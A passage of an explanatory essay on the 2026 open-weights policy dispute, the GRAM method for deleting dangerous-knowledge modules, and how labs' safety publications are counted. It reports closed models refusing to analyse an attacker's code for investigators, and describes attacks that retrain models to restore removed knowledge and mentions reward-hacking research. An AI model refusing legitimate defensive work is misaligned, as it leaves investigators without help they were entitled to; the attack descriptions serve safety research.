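This risk was central to a public dispute in July 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly matched the best American models at a much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation.

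On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against such restrictions (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and Dario Amodei replied in a statement on its website on 27 July.

Amodei and the signatories agreed that open weights have economic benefits because they give more people access to AI, increase competition and leave customers with more control. They also agreed about the main risk, since the signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights it has released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They disagreed about the implications for safety.

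**Safeguards.** The signatories argued that when many people can examine a model, they find its weaknesses and develop better protections. Amodei did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and added that it is very hard to apply guardrails to an open model or monitor its use. The evidence supports the signatories on how people invent safeguards, because outsiders needed the weights for much of the work on Gemma 3. But a new safeguard does not restrain a criminal who keeps an old copy of the weights. A company with a closed model can read the same research and protect all its users the next day, so open weights may improve the safety of closed models more than that of open ones.

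The signatories wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while even a very fast vaccine programme needs years to protect people.

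The signatories and Amodei could both be right, because the signatories' example was cybersecurity and Amodei's argument is stronger for biology, although how much current models would help an attacker is uncertain. After the attack on Hugging Face, American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, and investigators used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to review more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. This is good evidence that closed models can fail defenders in an emergency. But it doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and the companies could have avoided the problem by giving trusted investigators a version that refuses less.

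The signatories say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei doesn't answer this directly in his statement, and Anthropic had recently provided an example. On 12 June the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared service, so it turned off both models worldwide. Nobody could have turned off an open model worldwide, which would have reassured a hospital that depended on it but left the government with no remedy if the model had been dangerous.

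Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead he asked governments for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. The signatories also opposed prohibition but wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

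The timing of the tests is probably the most important practical difference. Zuckerberg plans to adjust if harmful examples emerge, but that may be too late once the weights are public, so Amodei's proposal makes more sense for the most capable models. A fair test would be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to count what people could do after removing the safeguards. Some models that would pass if kept closed would fail if released openly. Amodei said the result should come from testing and not from a decision in advance, but his critics might fear leaving it to the tests.

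He conceded that such testing would have to be global to work and would need China's cooperation. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too.

### Business interests

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics said its position protected that business. The investor Bill Gurley, quoted by The Next Web, wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to cripple open source. Anthropic also had a commercial grievance against Moonshot, which the White House had accused of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3.

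The Next Web also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June, Anthropic had objected to the government's order partly because other models already offered similar capabilities. The signatories could make the same argument against a ban on open weights, which would take a capability away mainly from people who follow the law. The best reply, which the outlet also gave, is that selling access to a model the company still controls is different from letting anyone keep a copy forever.

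Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. His proposals on chips and distillation would also help Anthropic commercially, so his opposition to a ban is weak evidence about his motives.

The signatories also had commercial interests in open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and many of the smaller signatories build products on weights they didn't have to pay to train. Meta released Muse Glimmer 17 days after signing.

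Google is a less obvious signatory. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI both offer mostly closed models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, written before the two companies changed their minds, named them alongside Anthropic as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Signing may have gone against Google's interest in protecting Gemini, but Google also has Gemma and a cloud business, and the letter didn't commit it to releasing anything.

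Both sides' self-interest is a reason to examine their claims carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether open models help attackers more than defenders. Signing the letter doesn't show that a signatory is open about safety research. The signatories did not promise to publish any, and Google signed while reportedly delaying some of its researchers' papers. Amodei didn't say in his statement whether the results of mandatory tests should be public. However, Anthropic had supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports. Axios reported that OpenAI, which had signed the letter, backed a version without that requirement.

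### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Amodei's statement cites one line of research that might make open weights safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called GRAM. AE Studio, a software and research company, did the work with Anthropic, and they published the paper and code that July.

Most safeguards are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but they leave that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead filter the training data, for instance by removing virology papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested this kind of filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters and found it effective at reducing knowledge related to biological threats. But a filtered model can't provide that knowledge to vaccine researchers either, and a company that also wants a version with the knowledge has to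 train another model at great expense.

GRAM produces both versions in one training run. The engineers add a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, next to the main network. If $h$ is what enters the layer, then what leaves it is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_iE_i(h)$$

Here $E_1$ is the main network, which is always on, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the engineers have turned a module on and 0 if they have turned it off.

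When the model trains on a virology paper, it predicts the text using both the main network and the virology module. The module always learns from the paper, while the main network learns from it only some of the time, or not at all, so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. During training on general text, the engineers sometimes turn on a random module so the model's general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present. Afterwards they can delete the virology module, or keep it for a trusted laboratory. With four modules, each either kept or deleted, they can make $2^4=16$ versions of the model.

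Roland and colleagues measured what each version knew with a compute ratio:

$$\frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to predict this text equally well}}{\text{training the ordinary model received in total}}$$

A score of 1 means the version is as good as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

The first experiment used a very small model and children's stories on 48 topics. With a topic's module on, GRAM scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With the module for stories about deadlines removed, GRAM scored 0.61 on those stories, against 0.65 for filtering. Neither score is close to zero, presumably because a model trained on other children's stories can predict much of a story on any topic.

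A more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering the data out before training. The researchers then tried to restore the removed subject, as an attacker might, by retraining the models on a small sample of it. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas a model given "unlearning" treatment after ordinary training recovered almost everything.

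GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter lets through an unlabelled virology paper, and the whole model then learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module tends to absorb much of what the model learns from such a paper, and deleting the module removes that part. This could matter a lot, since no company can label the whole internet correctly.

AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* explains that a developer would delete the dangerous modules before an open release. The downloaded file would then contain no virology module to turn back on. The developer could still offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers.

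The evidence is preliminary. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open has more than 160 times as many. Removal became more effective with size relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The tests measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a task. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of training text, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

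GRAM is an example of safety research from a closed developer that might help open developers most. Meta could try it on a future Muse model without Anthropic's permission. GRAM could address Amodei's worry about biology fairly well, since most people who download a model don't need advanced virology. It would work much less well for cybersecurity, because defenders need nearly the same knowledge as attackers. If Zhipu AI had removed that knowledge from GLM-5.2, the model would have been safer to release but probably far less useful to the people investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

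## Measuring how much safety research each developer publishes

Competitors can use the safety research in GRAM and Gemma Scope 2, but we can't judge how much each company publishes overall from a few examples. Several groups have counted safety papers by developer. When they count only research on severe risks, Anthropic comes first, Google DeepMind second and Meta a distant third. Under a broader definition of safety research, Google DeepMind comes first. The counts can't include research that a company kept private, so they don't measure how open each company is.

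### Counts of research on severe risks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has the most recent count. It covers research, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The institute leaves out capabilities research, model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

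| Publications | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 9 |

Google DeepMind's fall from 13 papers to 9 fits the reports of stricter paper review, but the numbers are too small to show much. A laboratory that averaged 11 papers a year could easily publish 13 one year and 9 another by chance. Google DeepMind also published 7 papers in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year.

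Yearly totals are a poor way to detect an embargo. A six-month delay moves some papers into the following year, so the total dips once, when the rule begins, and then recovers, even though every affected paper still comes out six months late.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an earlier count, made for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Meta is not included because the researchers studied only the three developers they considered the leaders. About 39% of the papers were on better ways to use human feedback, including RLHF, and 24% were on interpretability.

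Only one of the 80 papers involved deliberately creating a misaligned model to study it, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies' incentive to do such work to grow much. Anthropic has since done this kind of research in its reward-hacking experiments, so a count from 2024 is already a poor guide to what these companies study.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 6 from Meta. For the same year, the Future of Life Institute counted 20, 9 and 1. The review leaves out research on misuse, which should make its totals smaller, but it includes blog posts. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and describe the lists as "some outputs", so the totals are incomplete. Even so, Meta looks much less active in the Institute's count than in the review.

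### A broader count that includes Meta

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted research on any kind of harm from AI, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "trust", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from the companies.

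Google DeepMind was the only company that published more of these papers than every university in the study. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on citations, which count how often other researchers refer to a paper. The study's table of individual companies covers all their generative AI research, including work that has nothing to do with safety:

| All generative AI research | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
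| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Google DeepMind published nearly 16 times as many papers as Anthropic, so it could publish more safety research than Anthropic while devoting a smaller share of its work to safety. The Google DeepMind row also includes papers from the rest of Google, whereas Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain's papers from before the 2023 merger.

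Meta's total is probably too low because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. They collected papers from Anthropic's website because OpenAlex, the research database they used, contained no Anthropic papers.

The study also found that the companies and universities together published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and that output fell particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed. But output also fell noticeably at Microsoft and three of the universities, so Google's review can't explain the whole decline.

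Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about what companies choose to study. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The researchers argue that companies have little incentive to publicise harm from products they already sell. This is plausible, but the figure was only 6% for universities, which don't sell chatbots. Part of the explanation may be that only the companies can see how people use their products.

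Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version that uses the same papers, so it does not update the count.

### Why the totals disagree

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety research, so ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own. Meta's total depends especially on the definition because some of its work makes chatbots both safer and more useful. People might disagree, for example, about whether the paper on reducing unsafe answers and needless refusals is alignment research or product development.

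Companies also publish in different forms. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares 86 posts on Anthropic's blog with 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model classified each item as safety or non-safety based on its title. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell steadily, although the Future of Life Institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. These results can both be right if Anthropic's other posts increased faster. The author warns that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index.

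A careless count can badly overstate how much safety research a developer publishes. Longterm Wiki describes 240 Google DeepMind publications as safety-related, but the list includes papers on detecting gravitational waves and coordinating robot arms. The whole index held 233 papers in January 2026, so the count almost certainly covers every paper in it, regardless of subject.

Joint papers cause another disagreement. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a paper has ten authors, of whom two work at Anthropic and the first works at a university. Strauss and colleagues would give Anthropic credit for a fifth of the paper:

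$$\text{credit}=\frac{\text{authors from the company}}{\text{all authors}}=\frac{2}{10}=0.2$$

Delaney and colleagues would give Anthropic full credit for a paper if it appeared on the company's website and none otherwise, because they looked at the first author's employer. Dividing credit among contributors prevents a company from getting full credit for a small contribution. But it also penalises collaboration with universities, which is a way of sharing knowledge. For example, FAIR would get only part of the credit for HackBench.

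None of these rules measures importance. Despite its size, Gemma Scope 2 could count as one publication, the same as a short paper on a minor experiment. The Future of Life Institute says companies almost always release tools and data as part of a paper, so a tool rarely adds to the total.

Citations are a better measure of influence, but a few famous papers can dominate them. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper on RLHF with 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they included had 17,709 citations altogether, so adding that paper would have raised the company's total by almost three quarters. Citations also favour older work, and they measure how much other researchers used a paper, not whether it made any model safer.

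The counts also leave out some of the most useful disclosures. The Future of Life Institute excludes model cards, and Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards. Neither count therefore includes Anthropic's hundreds of pages of test results on Claude, although a customer or regulator would probably learn more from those than from most of the company's papers.

### How the scorecards rate sharing

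Two scorecards rate the companies on research and disclosure. AI Lab Watch (2025), which Rohin Shah prefers, gives percentages, and the Future of Life Institute gives letter grades.

| Rating | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch, boosting safety research, July 2025 | 68% | 56% | 28% |
| AI Lab Watch, sharing information on risks, July 2025 | 35% | 13% | 0% |
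| Future of Life Institute, information sharing, July 2026 | B+ | B− | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, existential safety, July 2026 | D+ | D | F |

AI Lab Watch's first category is the closest to a rating of research sharing. A company scores well by doing research on extreme risks, publishing it, mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to its models. The score combines how much research a company does with how much it shares. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the site, wrote that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls and that he stood by his written assessments more than the numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its ratings don't reflect anything the companies have done since.

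None of the ten indicators in the Future of Life Institute's grade for information sharing counts research papers, so a company could publish every safety paper it wrote and still get a poor grade. The indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, reports serious incidents, supports safety regulation and completed the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

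The grades can also change quickly. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave Anthropic an A− for information sharing, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D−. Seven months later, Anthropic's grade was slightly lower and the other two were higher. These changes are not evidence that Anthropic had begun withholding papers or that Google had relaxed its review.

The institute uses its count of papers in the grade for existential safety instead. Its expert reviewers considered the papers alongside each company's safety strategy, its monitoring of models used internally and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers chose their own weights, so nobody can work out how much the papers affected the grade. Anthropic got a D+ despite having the longest list of publications.

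Both scorecards put Anthropic first and Meta last of the three, but they are not independent. Stein-Perlman compiled the list of safety research up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, and the institute's staff extended it to May 2026. If he missed part of Meta's work, the institute may have missed it too.

### The research outsiders can't count

Even a perfect count of published papers would leave out the number needed to judge openness, which is how many studies the company completed. Consider two invented developers:

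| Invented example | Studies completed | Studies published | Share published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Developer B | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Developer A published 50 studies and Developer B published 30, but B is the more open company. Outsiders see only these counts, so they would probably call A more open.

A's larger output could still do more good, because it gives other developers 20 more studies to learn from. But readers can be more confident that B's published results reflect what it found, because B had no opportunity to select which studies to publish, while A might have published its 50 most flattering ones.

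The same problem affects the real totals. If $P$ is the number of studies a company published and $r$ is the share of its completed studies that it publishes, then the number it completed is

$$C=\frac{P}{r}$$

Suppose the Future of Life Institute's list is complete and, using invented percentages, that Anthropic publishes 90% of its safety studies and Google DeepMind publishes 60%. Anthropic would then have completed about 51 studies and Google DeepMind about 67, so Google DeepMind would have done more safety research but shared less of it. The same published totals would also be consistent with the reverse percentages, in which case Anthropic would have completed about 77 studies and Google DeepMind about 44.

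There is very little public evidence about what percentage of its safety research each developer publishes. Of the three, Anthropic seems to have come closest to giving a figure, stating that it publishes "the majority" of its longer-term technical safety research.

Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by asking what companies had an incentive to study. They considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. These incentives help explain why a topic might have few papers, but they can't show how many studies a company has left unpublished.

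The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty. It says companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell a company that does little safety work from one that does a lot but doesn't disclose it. A low count for Meta could mean that it does little safety work or that it publishes little of what it does.

### Figures that would reveal the withheld share

Companies could solve much of this problem by reporting what happens to papers in internal review. A yearly report from the invented Developer A might contain these figures:

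| Stage | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Completed | 100 |
| Submitted to publication review | 65 |
| Published | 50 |
| Delayed at the end of the year | 10 |
| Refused | 5 |

A has published only half its studies, but its reviewers refused just 5 of the 65 they received, or about 8%. Most of the unpublished studies, 35 in all, were never submitted for review. Some may have had dull results, and some researchers may not have had time to write theirs up. Others may not have submitted theirs because they expected a refusal. A short anonymous survey of staff could help distinguish between these explanations.

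The company should also say how long the delays lasted and which subjects the refused papers covered. Five refusals would matter little if all the papers explained how to defeat a safeguard that people still relied on, but a great deal if they all showed that A's chatbot was less safe than its rivals. A could give the general subject and the reason for each refusal without revealing the contents.

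The report should also count papers that reviewers approved only after changes. Otherwise it would record cases like Google's softened papers from 2020 as successes.

These figures would take little work to collect, because a company that requires approval for every paper presumably already records its decisions. The Future of Life Institute could also ask for them in the 35-question survey it sends companies about their safety practices, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered in 2026.

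The institute can't verify the answers, and a company that knew outsiders would judge its refusal rate could persuade researchers to withdraw papers before a formal decision. An outside evaluator with access to internal records could check for this. The private, time-stamped store of findings that Wasil and colleagues recommended would make the check easier, because the evaluator could compare its studies with the papers that reached review. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they begin for a similar reason, so that there is a public record of a trial even if nobody publishes the result. AI developers could do the same for large, planned safety tests, but registration would suit exploratory research less well, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will study.
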